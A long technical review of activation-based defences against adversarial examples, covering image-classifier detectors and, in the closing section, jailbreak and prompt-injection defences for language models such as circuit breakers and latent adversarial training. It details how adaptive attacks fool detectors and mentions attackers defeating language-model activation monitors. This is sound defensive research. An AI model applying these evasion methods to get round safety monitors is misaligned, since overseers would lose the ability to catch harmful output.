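Later experiments did not reproduce the good results that Ma and colleagues got by training on the fast gradient attack alone. In *Interpretable BoW Networks for Adversarial Example Detection* (2019), a LID detector trained on that attack scored between 66% and 68% on iterative and Carlini–Wagner images from CIFAR-10, compared with AUCs of 82% to 93% in the original paper. On MNIST, the later detector scored 29% against the Carlini–Wagner attack.

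In *Learning To Characterize Adversarial Subspaces*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained a LID detector on iterative attacks against one CIFAR-10 network and tested it on Carlini–Wagner attacks against another. Its AUC was 50.17%, no better than guessing. Even when training and testing used the same attack and network, the AUC against Carlini–Wagner ranged from 72.6% to 88.8% across three CIFAR-10 networks. The 98.94% AUC that Ma and colleagues reported in the original paper may therefore be partly due to the small network they used.

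The clearest evidence comes from *Unfolding Local Growth Rate Estimates for (Almost) Perfect Adversarial Detection* (Lorenz, Keuper and Keuper, 2023), which trained the original kind of detector on ImageNet using DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The detector's AUC was 0.0% on AutoAttack images and 0.3% on PGD images. An AUC near zero means the detector ranked almost every adversarial image as less suspicious than the clean ones. DeepFool and AutoAttack must therefore shift the LID estimates in opposite directions, at least in the layers that most influenced the detector.

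That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a high LID marks adversarial inputs in general. It may also help explain why training on mixed confidence levels worked so badly. Logistic regression gives each layer's estimate a fixed positive or negative weight, so it cannot flag both unusually high and unusually low values.

LID detectors trained on attacks such as PGD and Carlini–Wagner also have a high false-positive rate on every dataset tested except MNIST, according to *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review with its own experiments.

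### Attacks aimed at the detector

Mao and colleagues avoided the problem of changing neighbours by giving their attack a fixed target. They picked the nearest clean image with a different label and moved the adversarial image's activations towards those of the clean image. The attack therefore does not depend on which neighbours the detector uses. As the activations become more alike, the adversarial image also acquires the neighbours of a clean image. This attack fooled the LID detector up to 72% of the time.

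Mao and colleagues' attack got past their own detector only 16% of the time. The detector replaces the LID formula with a small transformer, the type of network used in language models. It receives the distance and class label of each of the 50 nearest neighbours and learns which patterns are suspicious. Mao and colleagues argue that its discrete inputs make it harder to attack with gradients, but that is also a reason to suspect obfuscated gradients. Their attack used only a rough substitute for the gradient, so the 16% does not show how well a stronger attack would do.

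### multiLID

Lorenz and colleagues instead kept LID's ingredients but stopped averaging them. Very different neighbourhoods can have the same LID. Distances of 1.82, 1.82, 1.82 and 4, for example, give the same estimate of 1.7 as distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Their method, multiLID, passes every term of the sum to the detector separately:

multiLID(x)ᵢ = −ln(rᵢ / r_k), for i = 1, …, k.

With 20 neighbours and 13 layers, each image gets 260 numbers instead of 13. A random forest also replaced logistic regression. It is a collection of decision trees that can flag both high and low values as suspicious.

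The original detector performed poorly in these tests when there were many classes. Trained and tested on the Carlini–Wagner attack, it had an AUC of 91.2% on CIFAR-10 but only 56.3% on CIFAR-100 and 62.0% on ImageNet. One possible reason is that a minibatch of 100 images contains about one per class for CIFAR-100 and none from most ImageNet classes. The new detector had an AUC of 100.0% on all three datasets for all six attacks, including AutoAttack.

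These perfect scores are for a detector trained on the same attack with the same settings. When Lorenz and colleagues trained on one attack and tested on another, detection worked well for some pairs but not others. They report no adaptive attack and "do not claim to have solved the actual problem". The attack by Mao and colleagues would be a natural test, since multiLID is computed from the same neighbour distances. An image with the same activations as a clean image would also have the same multiLID values.

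### Gradients, prompts and speech

Researchers were still developing versions of the idea in 2025 and 2026, often for other kinds of data. *GradID* (Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki, 2025) measures the dimension of gradients instead of activations. For each input, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights in the network's last layer, adds it to a reference set of gradients from clean images, and checks whether the set's estimated dimension changes.

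They expect adversarial inputs to have a lower dimension here, not a higher one. They reason that the loss is very steep around an adversarial input, which forces the gradients into a few directions. They report detection rates above 92% on CIFAR-10 against attacks that include Carlini–Wagner and AutoAttack. However, they define the loss using the true label, which a defender does not have for a new image. A detector in real use would need a substitute, such as the network's own prediction, and the gradients could then differ considerably.

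*CurvaLID* (Yung, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies LID to adversarial prompts, which are designed to make a language model produce harmful output. Estimating LID for single words did not work because their nearest neighbours were mostly punctuation and common words such as articles. *CurvaLID* instead represents each prompt as one point, using a small separate network trained to tell four collections of harmless prompts apart. The average LID was 19.5 for adversarial prompts and 3.5 for harmless ones. Together, LID and a measure of how sharply the meaning turns from word to word correctly identified all the adversarial prompts in the main test and 98.4% of the harmless ones.

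The harmless test prompts came from the same four collections that the small network had learned to recognise. Other harmless prompts might lie far from these collections and also get a high LID, so the false-positive rate could be higher in ordinary use. The adversarial prompts also came from existing collections, and their writers had not tried to lower the LID.

*Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026) uses LID only as a diagnostic for two speech models, WavLM and wav2vec 2.0. At each layer, it compares adversarial disturbances with harmless ones of matched loudness.

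### An adaptive test from 2026

In *GeoDetect*, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested LID on models that match images with text, such as CLIP. These models learn to give a picture and its caption similar activations. When CLIP had to match photographs with captions, LID detected ordinary attacks on it with AUCs between 96.6% and 99.98%. But for the attack with an AUC of 96.6%, catching 95% of the adversarial inputs meant rejecting 25.6% of the clean ones.

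The adaptive attack subtracts a multiple of the LID from the objective it maximises. It computes LID from one batch of clean images and the detector uses a different batch, so the attacker cannot rely on knowing the exact neighbours the detector will use. The table gives the detector's AUC under the ordinary and adaptive attacks for two collections of captioned photographs, Flickr30k and COCO. ALBEF and TCL also combine the image and text activations in a further network, which the joint attack targets.

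| Model and attack | Flickr30k, ordinary | Flickr30k, adaptive | COCO, ordinary | COCO, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with a ResNet, image attack | 98.45% | 83.81% | 99.54% | 93.14% |
| CLIP with a transformer, image attack | 99.37% | 31.56% | 99.98% | 83.82% |
| ALBEF, image attack | 94.99% | 71.78% | 91.80% | 89.86% |
| ALBEF, joint attack | 74.26% | 89.83% | 79.85% | 92.31% |
| TCL, image attack | 90.88% | 77.15% | 89.32% | 88.70% |
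| TCL, joint attack | 84.72% | 91.83% | 83.95% | 94.64% |

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues conclude that the detector remains robust and reliably separates adversarial from clean inputs on all the models. The AUC of 31.56%, where an operator might have expected 99%, contradicts this. It means that the detector usually scored the adversarial image as less suspicious than the clean one, so reversing its ranking would have given better results.

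Trying to lower the LID of the joint attacks made them easier to detect. An attacker would therefore use the ordinary version, so the relevant figure for ALBEF on Flickr30k is 74.26%, not the adaptive version's 89.83%. The comparison is slightly inexact for ALBEF and TCL because the adaptive tests used smaller batches and fewer neighbours.

The better adaptive results, such as those on COCO, may also overstate the detector's strength. The attack follows the gradient of the LID term, the step that failed in 2018. Using a different batch for detection makes the test more realistic, but the neighbours can still change as the attack alters the image. An attacker could average the gradient over many clean batches, or push the image's activations towards those of a chosen clean image, as Mao and colleagues did.

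## Do density, distance or noise tests on hidden layers detect attacks?

Some detectors compute the local intrinsic dimensionality of a network's activations. Others measure how common an input's activations are, how far they lie from those of the training images, or how much the output varies under random disturbance. Most of these other detectors catch standard attacks at least some of the time. Attackers who took the detector into account evaded nearly all of them, though sometimes only with larger changes to the image.

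The table compares oblivious with adaptive attacks. Carlini and Wagner measured the first six rows, Borji the Mahalanobis row, and Tramèr and colleagues the adaptive result for logit noise. The detector's designers reported the 71.4% in that last row. Changes are measured by average ℓ2 distance, relative to an attack on the same network without the detector.

| Detector | Images | Oblivious attack | Adaptive attack |
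|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | MNIST | detected | evades with changes 1.9 times as large |
| Kernel density | CIFAR-10 | not reliably detected | not needed |
| Dropout uncertainty | MNIST | 75% detected | 98% evade, with changes 1.8 times as large |
| Dropout uncertainty | CIFAR-10 | 95% detected | 98% evade, with changes about 5 times as large |
| Detector sub-network | CIFAR-10 | 81% detected, 28% false positives | evades with changes 1.3 times as large |
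| Principal components, first stage | CIFAR-10 | 56% detected, 40% false positives | not needed |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10, heavily distorted | 100% detected, 5% false positives | 0% detected |
| Noise test on logits | CIFAR-10 | 71.4% detected | 0% detected |

### How common are the activations?

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues proposed two of these detectors in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017). Their kernel density detector checks whether many training images have similar activations in the last hidden layer. If h(x) is the vector of these activations and t is the class that the network assigns to x, the density is

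KDE(x) = (1/|Xₜ|) Σ exp( −‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ² ), summed over all s in Xₜ.

Here Xₜ is the set of training images of class t, and σ determines how quickly a training image's contribution falls with distance. A training image with identical activations contributes 1 to the sum, one at distance σ contributes 0.37, and one at distance 3σ contributes almost nothing. The detector rejects inputs whose density is below a threshold. The formula printed in Carlini and Wagner's paper lacks the minus sign. Without it, inputs far from all training images would get the highest density.

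80% of adversarial CIFAR-10 images had a higher density than their originals, so a threshold that caught most attacks would reject even more of the normal images. Carlini and Wagner tried a statistical test that compares two whole sets of images, but it could not distinguish CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images from adversarial ones either.

The density detector did better on MNIST, where the attacker had to adapt. Carlini and Wagner added a penalty to their usual objective:

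max( −log KDE(x′) − m, 0 ),

where m is the median of −log KDE over the training images. The penalty disappears once the adversarial image has a higher density than half of the training images. They first made an ordinary adversarial image and then adjusted it until it passed the detector, which let them weight the two goals differently in each phase. The average change rose from 2.05 to 3.81, at which point people begin to notice it.

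The attacker needs little knowledge of the defender's data. The attack estimated the density from only 100 random training images. It worked equally well when the attacker had 5% of the training data and the defender used the other 95%. Carlini and Wagner think the detector works on MNIST because it is in effect a nearest-neighbour classifier, a type already known to resist attacks on that dataset.

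### Do random versions of the network agree?

The other detector from Feinman and colleagues leaves dropout on and runs the network L times on the same image. If F_r(x) is the vector of class probabilities in run r, the uncertainty is

U(x) = (1/L) Σ ‖F_r(x)‖² − ‖ (1/L) Σ F_r(x) ‖².

U is the sum of the variances of the class probabilities across runs, so it is zero if every run gives the same probabilities. Carlini and Wagner used 30 runs and, on MNIST, set the threshold at 0.02. If the network is completely certain in each run but chooses a different class in one of them, U is 0.064 and the detector rejects the image.

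With this threshold, the detector caught 96% of adversarial digits from two weak attacks, with fewer than 1% false positives. It also caught most images from the Carlini–Wagner attack.

The first adaptive attack treated the detector as an extra class that the image had to avoid, but the detector still caught 60% of the images. The attack failed for a numerical reason. U depends on probabilities instead of logits, so no single weighting of the two goals worked throughout the attack.

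Carlini and Wagner then left U out of the objective. They fixed K random dropout patterns and minimised the sum of the ordinary attack losses on the K resulting networks, looking for one change to the input that made all of them choose the target class. If nearly all random versions agree on the wrong class, the uncertainty is automatically low. The attack uses the same principle as expectation over transformation and succeeded 98% of the time.

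Carlini and Wagner considered dropout uncertainty the only one of the ten detectors they tested that was not completely broken. An image that fools many random versions of a network resembles one that transfers between separately trained networks, and on CIFAR-10 transferable images require a change about four times as large. The changes that evaded the detector had an average ℓ2 size of 1.1. Carlini and Wagner found this imperceptible, but it is more than twice the budget of 0.5 that later evaluations commonly use. Dropout uncertainty might therefore look better in a test with a fixed budget than it did in theirs, which did not limit the size of the change.

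### Detectors trained on hidden layers

In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017), Metzen and colleagues attach a small detector network to a hidden layer of the classifier. They train it on clean and adversarial images. It outputs a number D(x), and the probability that the input is adversarial is

1 / (1 + exp(−D(x))).

When Carlini and Wagner rebuilt this detector, it caught 99% of the images from the fast gradient sign method and JSMA. It caught 81% of the images from their own attack, and it also rejected 28% of normal images. They found the detector hard to train and very sensitive to its settings, so its designers might have done somewhat better.

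The adaptive attack combines the classifier and the detector into one network with an extra class for "adversarial". The N ordinary classes keep their logits, and the extra one gets

G(x)_N+1 = (D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z(x)ⱼ.

Suppose the highest ordinary logit is 8. If D(x) = 0.5, the extra logit is 12 and the combined network G classifies the image as adversarial. If D(x) = −0.5, the extra logit is 4 and G keeps the ordinary class. An attacker can run the usual Carlini–Wagner attack on G, because any image that G assigns to an ordinary wrong class has also passed the detector. Multiplying by the highest logit keeps all the logits on a similar scale, which avoids the numerical problem that had protected dropout uncertainty.

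The average change needed on CIFAR-10 rose only from 0.169 to 0.227, and changes of either size are invisible. The attacker also does not need access to the defender's detector. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner trained two detectors on different halves of the data and attacked one of them. Of the resulting images, 84% also evaded the other detector, and larger changes raised this to 98%.

Retraining the whole classifier with an extra class for adversarial images gave similar results. On MNIST, this method caught 98.5% of oblivious attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded every time with changes about 10% larger. Carlini and Wagner found that, of the ten detectors, those that were themselves neural networks were the least effective, which is unsurprising because adversarial examples can fool neural networks.

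Li and Li (2016) use simpler classifiers in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*. For each convolutional layer i, the detector expresses the activations hᵢ(x) in terms of their principal components. It then computes a linear score. In outline,

sᵢ(x) = wᵢ · Vᵢᵀ(hᵢ(x) − h̄ᵢ) + bᵢ,

where h̄ᵢ is the layer's average activation vector, the columns of Vᵢ are the principal directions, and training sets wᵢ and bᵢ. These classifiers form a cascade, which accepts an input only if the classifier at every layer accepts it.

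Each stage of a cascade must almost never reject normal images, because false positives accumulate. If five independent stages each rejected 40% of normal images, only about 8% (0.6⁵) would pass all five. Li and Li had reported a first stage that caught 80% of adversarial ImageNet images made with an older attack, with no false positives. When Carlini and Wagner trained and tested the detector on their own attack, the first stage had a false-positive rate of about 40%. The full cascade rejected 92% of normal MNIST images and 98% of normal CIFAR-10 images, so Carlini and Wagner did not need an adaptive attack.

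### Distance from the class averages

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure how far an input's activations are from the average of each class. They compute the average activation vector μ_c for every class c, and a single covariance matrix Σ that describes how activations vary around these averages. The score is

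M(x) = max over c of −(h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c).

Apart from the minus sign, this is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average. Unlike ordinary distance, it accounts for how much the activations usually vary in each direction. If their standard deviation is 10 in one direction and 1 in another, moving 5 units adds 0.25 to the squared distance in the first direction and 25 in the second. A low score means that the activations are unusual for every class.

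The method assumes that each class's activations follow a normal distribution and that all classes share the same covariance. The class probabilities then have the same form as a softmax output, so the assumption is at least compatible with an ordinary classifier. Lee and colleagues also found that choosing the class with the nearest average activation was about as accurate as using the network's own output.

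The detector has two refinements. It changes the image slightly in the direction that raises the detector's score, which the researchers found separates normal from abnormal inputs better. It also computes scores at several layers and combines them using weights from a logistic regression trained on normal and adversarial images. The table gives AUCs for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. "Density and confidence" combines kernel density with the network's highest class probability.

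| Detector | Fast gradient | Iterative | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density and confidence | 81.21% | 82.28% | 81.07% | 55.93% |
| LID | 99.69% | 96.28% | 88.51% | 82.23% |
| Mahalanobis | 99.94% | 99.57% | 91.57% | 95.84% |
| Mahalanobis, trained on fast gradient only | 99.94% | 98.91% | 78.06% | 93.90% |

The paper's introduction gives 95.8% as the share of Carlini–Wagner attacks detected at a 5% false-positive rate, but the results section lists the same figure as an AUC, which is a less demanding measure. All four attacks tested were standard ones that were not designed to evade the detector.

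In July 2026, Borji tested the Mahalanobis detector on heavily distorted images that keep their original label. Formally, each satisfies

‖x′ − x‖₂ ≥ d and f(x′) = y,

where d is a minimum change, not a maximum. The attack lowers the classification loss for the true label y and pushes the image back out whenever it gets closer to the original than d. In a pilot study with five participants, people recognised 88% of the images at d = 2.5 but only 8% at d = 16. The last figure comes from just 12 judgements. The network kept the correct label every time.

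Two common tests based on the network's outputs flagged none of these images, because the network was confident and its answer was formally correct. The Mahalanobis detector flagged all of them at a false-positive rate of 5%. Borji then gave the attacker the objective

L(x′, y) + λ · (Mahalanobis distance of x′).

With λ = 0.001, detection fell from 100% to 0%. The network kept the label on every image, and the images were as distorted as before. A second detector fitted to different data also detected nothing, so the attacker did not need the defender's exact class averages. The attack began to fail only when λ was much larger, because lowering the distance then mattered more than keeping the label.

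This shows that an attacker can easily make an unusual Mahalanobis distance normal, but this attacker was allowed larger changes than usual. The changes had an ℓ2 length of about 12, or typically 0.22 per value, which is seven times the standard limit of 0.031. The detector also caught 98% of ordinary PGD images, and Borji's adaptive test does not show how far this rate would fall if the attacker could make only small changes. The detector's high detection rates may also depend on the type of network. On a vision transformer, the same kind of detector caught only 43% to 50% of the distorted images, even without an adaptive attack.

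### Does noise change the answer?

*The Odds Are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) assumes that noise affects adversarial images more than natural ones. If y is the class that the network predicts and i is another class, let Δ_y,i(x) = z(x)ᵢ − z(x)_y be the difference between their logits. The detector adds random noise δ to the image many times and computes the average

Δ̄_y,i(x) = E[ Δ_y,i(x + δ) − Δ_y,i(x) ].

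This is the average amount by which noise reduces the predicted class's lead over class i. The detector rejects the image if the reduction exceeds a threshold for any i.

Suppose the network scores "dog" 6 higher than "cat" for a natural photograph of a dog, and noise reduces this lead by 1, to 5. An adversarial image just across the boundary might be labelled "cat" with a lead of 0.1. Under noise, "dog" might lead by 2, which means the lead of "cat" has fallen by 2.1. PGD raises the wrong class's score as high as possible, so its image might have a lead of 30 that noise reduces by 18, to 12. A test that flags reductions above 1.5 would catch both attacks and pass the natural photograph.

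Roth and colleagues also tried a PGD attack that averaged over the noise. The attack made the wrong answer more stable but still gave the wrong class an abnormally large lead, so the detector caught most of these images too. Tramèr and colleagues realised that a successful adversarial image needs both a lead and a resistance to noise typical of natural images.

They therefore picked a natural image xₜ from another class and copied its logits, using PGD to minimise

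‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖².

This attack always fooled the classifier with changes of up to 8/255. The detector caught 17% of the attacked images when it used one type of noise and 10% when it used ten, because combining ten tests requires looser thresholds to avoid extra false positives. When the attackers also averaged the attack's objective over the noise, detection fell to 0%, below the rate at which the detector rejects natural images.

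A related detector adds a second check, which counts how many steps an attack needs to change the network's answer for the input. Tramèr and colleagues bypassed this detector too, with an attack designed specifically for it.

Mao and colleagues had used the same kind of imitation against LID, and it threatens most of the other detectors too. If an attacked input exactly matched another input's activations at one layer, it would also match them at every later layer, and any density or distance computed there would be the same. In practice the attacker gets only an approximate match within the allowed perturbation, and the match must be closer to fool a detector that also uses early layers.

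Adversarially trained networks are harder to exploit this way because small changes to an image rarely give it the logits of another class. Tramèr and colleagues expect their attack to fail on such a network but leave open whether the noise test would then be useful.

### Fooling two systems with one budget

An attacker who faces a detector must get a wrong answer and avoid detection within the same perturbation budget. The usual approach is to minimise a weighted sum,

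L(x′, t) + λ · g(x′),

where L is the loss for the target class t and g is the detector's score, which is negative when it accepts the image. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, explain why this often fails. The attack may keep lowering a detector score that is already low enough while the classifier still gives the right answer. The best λ may also change during the attack.

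Their attack works on one condition at a time. It follows the classifier's gradient until the network gives the target class, then the detector's gradient, and switches back whenever the target class is lost. A second version also removes the part of each step that would disturb the other condition. When it works on the classifier, it moves against the direction

v = ∇L − ( (∇L · ∇g) / ‖∇g‖² ) ∇g.

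Since v is perpendicular to ∇g, a small step hardly changes the detector's score.

They tested these attacks on four published detectors, two of which examine hidden activations. With changes of up to 0.031 and a false-positive rate of 5%, classification accuracy fell to 0% and the detectors caught 0% of the adversarial images. At 0.01, whichever version did better succeeded between 83% and 100% of the time, whereas attacks in the original papers had succeeded at most 13% of the time. Neither version was always better. Against one detector at 0.01, the simpler version succeeded 83% of the time and the perpendicular one only 37%.

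### Is detection easier than classification?

Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that any robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier for attacks half as large. This challenges one reason researchers turned to detection, which is that recognising an attack seems easier than classifying the attacked input correctly.

Consider a classifier with a detector, and an image x with true class y. The system is robust on x at distance ε if two conditions hold:

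1. It accepts x and labels it y.
2. For every point within ε of x, it either rejects the point or labels it y.

The second condition covers every possible attack within the budget, not just those researchers have tried. The proof also needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, as ℓ2 and ℓ∞ do.

Tramèr builds a new classifier that never rejects anything. Given an input z, it works as follows.

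1. If the original system accepts z, return the label it gives.
2. Otherwise, search all points within ε/2 of z for one that the original system accepts, and return the label of that point.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to produce z. If the original system accepts z, the label must be y by the second condition. If it rejects z, the search must succeed, because the system accepts x and x lies within ε/2 of z. The search may find some other accepted point w, but w is within ε/2 of z and therefore within ε of x, so its label must also be y. The new classifier therefore labels z correctly in every case.

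The distance halves because the attacker and the search each use half of ε. Error-correcting codes have the same property, since a code that can detect any 2k errors can correct any k. The argument applies to each image separately, so a system that is robust on 90% of images at 16/255 would give a classifier with at least 90% robust accuracy at 8/255.

Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects an input whenever some point within ε/2 of it gets a different label. If an attacked input is within ε of the original input x, the point halfway between them is within ε/2 of both. The classifier labels that point correctly, so the detector rejects the attacked input if the classifier mislabels it.

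These constructions are impractical. For a CIFAR-10 image, they would have to search a region in 3,072 dimensions, and no known method does this both efficiently and reliably. A fast robust detector could therefore exist even if no fast robust classifier does, which is why the title includes "nearly".

The proof is still useful for checking claims. The top CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255. A detector that achieved 95% at 16/255 would imply a classifier over 20 percentage points better, though perhaps a very slow one. More likely, the attacks used to test the detector were too weak. Tramèr applied this check to more than a dozen published detectors, and most of their claims implied classifiers far more robust than any known.

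### Adversarially trained detectors

Designers can make detection robust by training the detectors on attacks against them. Asymmetrical adversarial training, the defence with one detector for each class, does this by raising the true class's detector score on clean images and lowering the other detectors' scores on the worst altered images that PGD can find.

Tramèr and colleagues believe the robustness remaining after their attacks is real, partly because maximising a detector's score with no limit on the perturbation produces recognisable pictures of its class, as it does with other robust networks. But ordinary adversarial training does better than either version of the defence, so it does not show that detection is an easier route to robustness.

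They also point out that the true class's detector is never trained on altered images, so it does not learn to recognise its own class under attack. Training all the detectors on altered images might help, but they did not test this.

### U-CAN

Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain*, train their detector, U-CAN, without adversarial images. They leave the classifier unchanged and attach a small network to each of several hidden layers. Each network maps its layer's activations to a point on a sphere. Training moves points for images of the same class closer together and points for different classes further apart, which should make it easier to notice an input that moves from one class towards another. An existing detector then uses these points instead of the original activations.

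On average over 54 combinations of images, networks and attacks, U-CAN raised the F1 score of one existing detector from 78.3% to 90.1%, while the best rival method scored 88.9%. F1 combines the share of attacks detected with the share of flagged inputs that are attacks. However, each threshold was chosen to maximise F1 on the attack in question, which a defender could not do without knowing the attack.

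Under an adaptive attack, U-CAN's average score fell to 70.0%, while an older nearest-neighbour detector without U-CAN averaged 71.2%. A detector that flagged every input in a balanced test would score 66.7%, because it would catch all the attacks and half of the inputs it flagged would be attacks. On a set of animal photographs, U-CAN scored 66.6% with all three networks, no better than flagging everything.

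The attack also relies on imitation, moving an image's activations towards those of clean images from the nearest wrong class. Other researchers had designed it for the nearest-neighbour detector, so it does not directly target the networks U-CAN adds, and an attack that did might work better. Mizrahi and colleagues therefore show that U-CAN improves detection of standard attacks, but not that it withstands attackers who know how it works.

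Tramèr's check would have raised doubts about U-CAN before any adaptive test. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, U-CAN scored 96.5% against AutoAttack at 16/255, so on a balanced test its false-positive rate and share of missed attacks add up to at most about 7%. If that held against every attack, it would imply a classifier with robust accuracy of about 93% at 8/255, minus the original network's errors on clean images. Under the adaptive attack, the F1 score for this network was 80.6%.

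### A provable detector

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, October 2026) presents a detector with a mathematical guarantee. For each image, the detector compares the network's activations, which an attack must change, with a coarsened copy of the image, which should change less.

To make the copy, the detector turns each pixel value into a whole number and rounds it to a nearby prime. If it keeps two decimal places, 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41. A secret bit for each pixel value determines whether the detector rounds down to 0.37 or up to 0.41. Changing 0.38 to 0.385 makes no difference, because both become 38.

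The detector finds the input's neighbours in each representation and compares the two neighbourhoods using the Gromov–Wasserstein distance. This measure matches the points in the two sets so that the pairwise distances within one agree as closely as possible with those within the other, and gives the remaining mismatch. A classifier combines six such comparisons into a decision.

The central theorem gives a lower bound on the disagreement for an adversarial input:

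GW² ≥ 2θ(1 − θ) · max(γ − D, 0)².

Here γ is the gap between an inner and an outer group of neighbours in a space built from the network's activations, θ is the share of neighbours in the outer group, and D is the diameter of the neighbourhood in the space built from the coarsened images. If θ = 0.5, γ = 3 and D = 2, the disagreement is at least 0.5. If D is instead 3 or more, the bound is zero and therefore uninformative.

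A second theorem has the same limitation, because it guarantees a difference of at least τ between clean and adversarial disagreement but allows τ to be zero. Kaul and colleagues prove that thresholding works when τ is positive and the detector estimates the disagreement accurately enough. The results also rely on assumptions about how the network responds to small changes, and they cover only local neighbourhoods, although the detector also uses global ones.

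The theorems therefore don't guarantee that the detector catches every adversarial example within a budget. An attacker influences γ by choosing the resulting activations, and could try to reduce the guaranteed difference to zero. The stated growth of τ also depends on the size of the change, not on whether the change fools the network, so harmless noise of the same size might increase the difference too.

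On CIFAR-10, the detector correctly labelled 97.9% of clean and AutoAttack images as clean or adversarial, compared with 68.9% for the Mahalanobis detector. Its accuracy was between 84% and 90% under two adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10 and two sets of small greyscale images. In a test with equal numbers of clean and attacked images, a detector with 84% accuracy that wrongly flagged 5% of the clean images would catch 73% of the attacks.

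The adaptive attackers knew the design but not the secret bits, so they had to optimise over guesses. These bits act as a fixed key, unlike random values redrawn for each input. The 84% to 90% figure therefore applies only while the key stays secret.

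## Do activation defences work for language models?

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it computes a vector of activations, called a hidden state, for each token. A prompt of 1,000 tokens in a model with 32 layers produces 32,000 hidden states, so a defender has far more activations to inspect or transform than in an image classifier. Activation defences stop most of the fixed attacks researchers have tried. Against attackers who adapt, protection ranges from strong to almost none, sometimes for the same method on different models.

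### How these attacks differ from attacks on images

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in a web page, email or other document that the model reads while working for someone else. The model then follows the instruction as if its user had given it.

An attacker can change pixel values by tiny amounts but has to replace whole tokens, and the gradient is only a guide to which replacements might help. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) points out that gradient methods cannot generate such attacks directly, because turning text into tokens is not differentiable.

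There is also no agreed perturbation budget, the distance that separates permitted changes from forbidden ones. A jailbreak may reword the whole request or surround it with pages of other text. Tramèr's check on detectors compares robustness at ε and ε/2, but there is no standard ε to use here.

A language model's output has no correct label to check it against, so a person or another language model has to judge whether it is harmful. Researchers report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the behaviour the attacker wanted. This rate depends on the requests, the judge and the number of attempts allowed, so figures from different papers are rarely comparable.

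### Circuit breakers

Attacks can take any number of forms, but the hidden states that produce harmful text may be similar whichever prompt led to them. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, use this idea to fine-tune a model so that it cannot continue a harmful answer. They train a copy of the model on harmful responses x_s and ordinary conversations x_r, and compare its hidden states with those of the frozen original:

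L_reroute = ReLU( cos( h_orig(x_s), h_new(x_s) ) )

L_retain = ‖ h_orig(x_r) − h_new(x_r) ‖₂

If the original hidden state is (3, 4), a new state of (4, −3) has the same length but is perpendicular to it, so the cosine and the rerouting loss are both zero. ReLU stops the training from pushing the states any further apart. The retain loss keeps the hidden states for ordinary conversations where they were. At step t of T, the total loss is

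α(1 − t/2T) · L_reroute + α(t/2T) · L_retain,

so training starts with rerouting alone and ends with equal weight on both.

Models that already refuse harmful requests rarely produce the text this method needs. For these models, Zou and colleagues removed the requests and trained on the harmful responses alone. They also added refusals to the ordinary conversations so that the models would keep their ability to refuse.

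A circuit breaker has an easier task than a module that corrects an image classifier, because it succeeds even if the model produces gibberish, while the module has to recover the right answer.

Circuit breakers reduced the average compliance rate across direct requests and nine kinds of attack from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3-8B. An adversarially trained Mistral averaged 31.7%. It did slightly better than circuit breakers on the attack used in its training (7.8% compared with 11.2%) but much worse on most of the others. Circuit breakers barely changed the models' scores on standard tests of ability, but the share of ordinary user requests that Llama refused rose from 2.2% to 6.2%.

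Some of these attackers could change the model's internal vectors directly, but none of the attacks was designed to counter the rerouting, so the low compliance rates measure protection against ready-made attacks. Derya and Sunar (2026) note in *Revisiting JBShield* that adaptive attackers have since defeated circuit breakers and several activation monitors.

Zou and colleagues also tested a defence that leaves the model unchanged but stops it when a small classifier labels any token's hidden state as harmful. Averaged over five tests, attacks on Llama succeeded 6.8% of the time with this classifier and 3.1% with circuit breakers. Much of the benefit may therefore come from reading or rerouting hidden states throughout the answer.

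Circuit breakers also reduced compliance with harmful requests by 84% in a model that accepts images, under a 1,000-step PGD attack with a budget of 32/255. However, Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot protect an image classifier, because no class label is harmful in itself.

### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training applies the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues to hidden states. Hidden states are continuous, so the trainer can attack them with ordinary gradients, which is difficult with discrete tokens. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) adds that hidden states represent high-level concepts more abstractly than text does, so training on them may have a more lasting effect.

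Let f be the part of the model before the attacked layer and g the part after it. For a prompt x with a harmless completion y and a harmful completion ỹ, the training solves

min over θ of max over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) − L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ).

The inner attack makes the harmful completion more likely and the harmless one less likely, while the outer training does the opposite. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes one implementation in full. The implementation limits the ℓ2 norm of δ to 6.0 and attacks the input embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24. It uses 16 PGD steps for each attack and 500 steps of fine-tuning.

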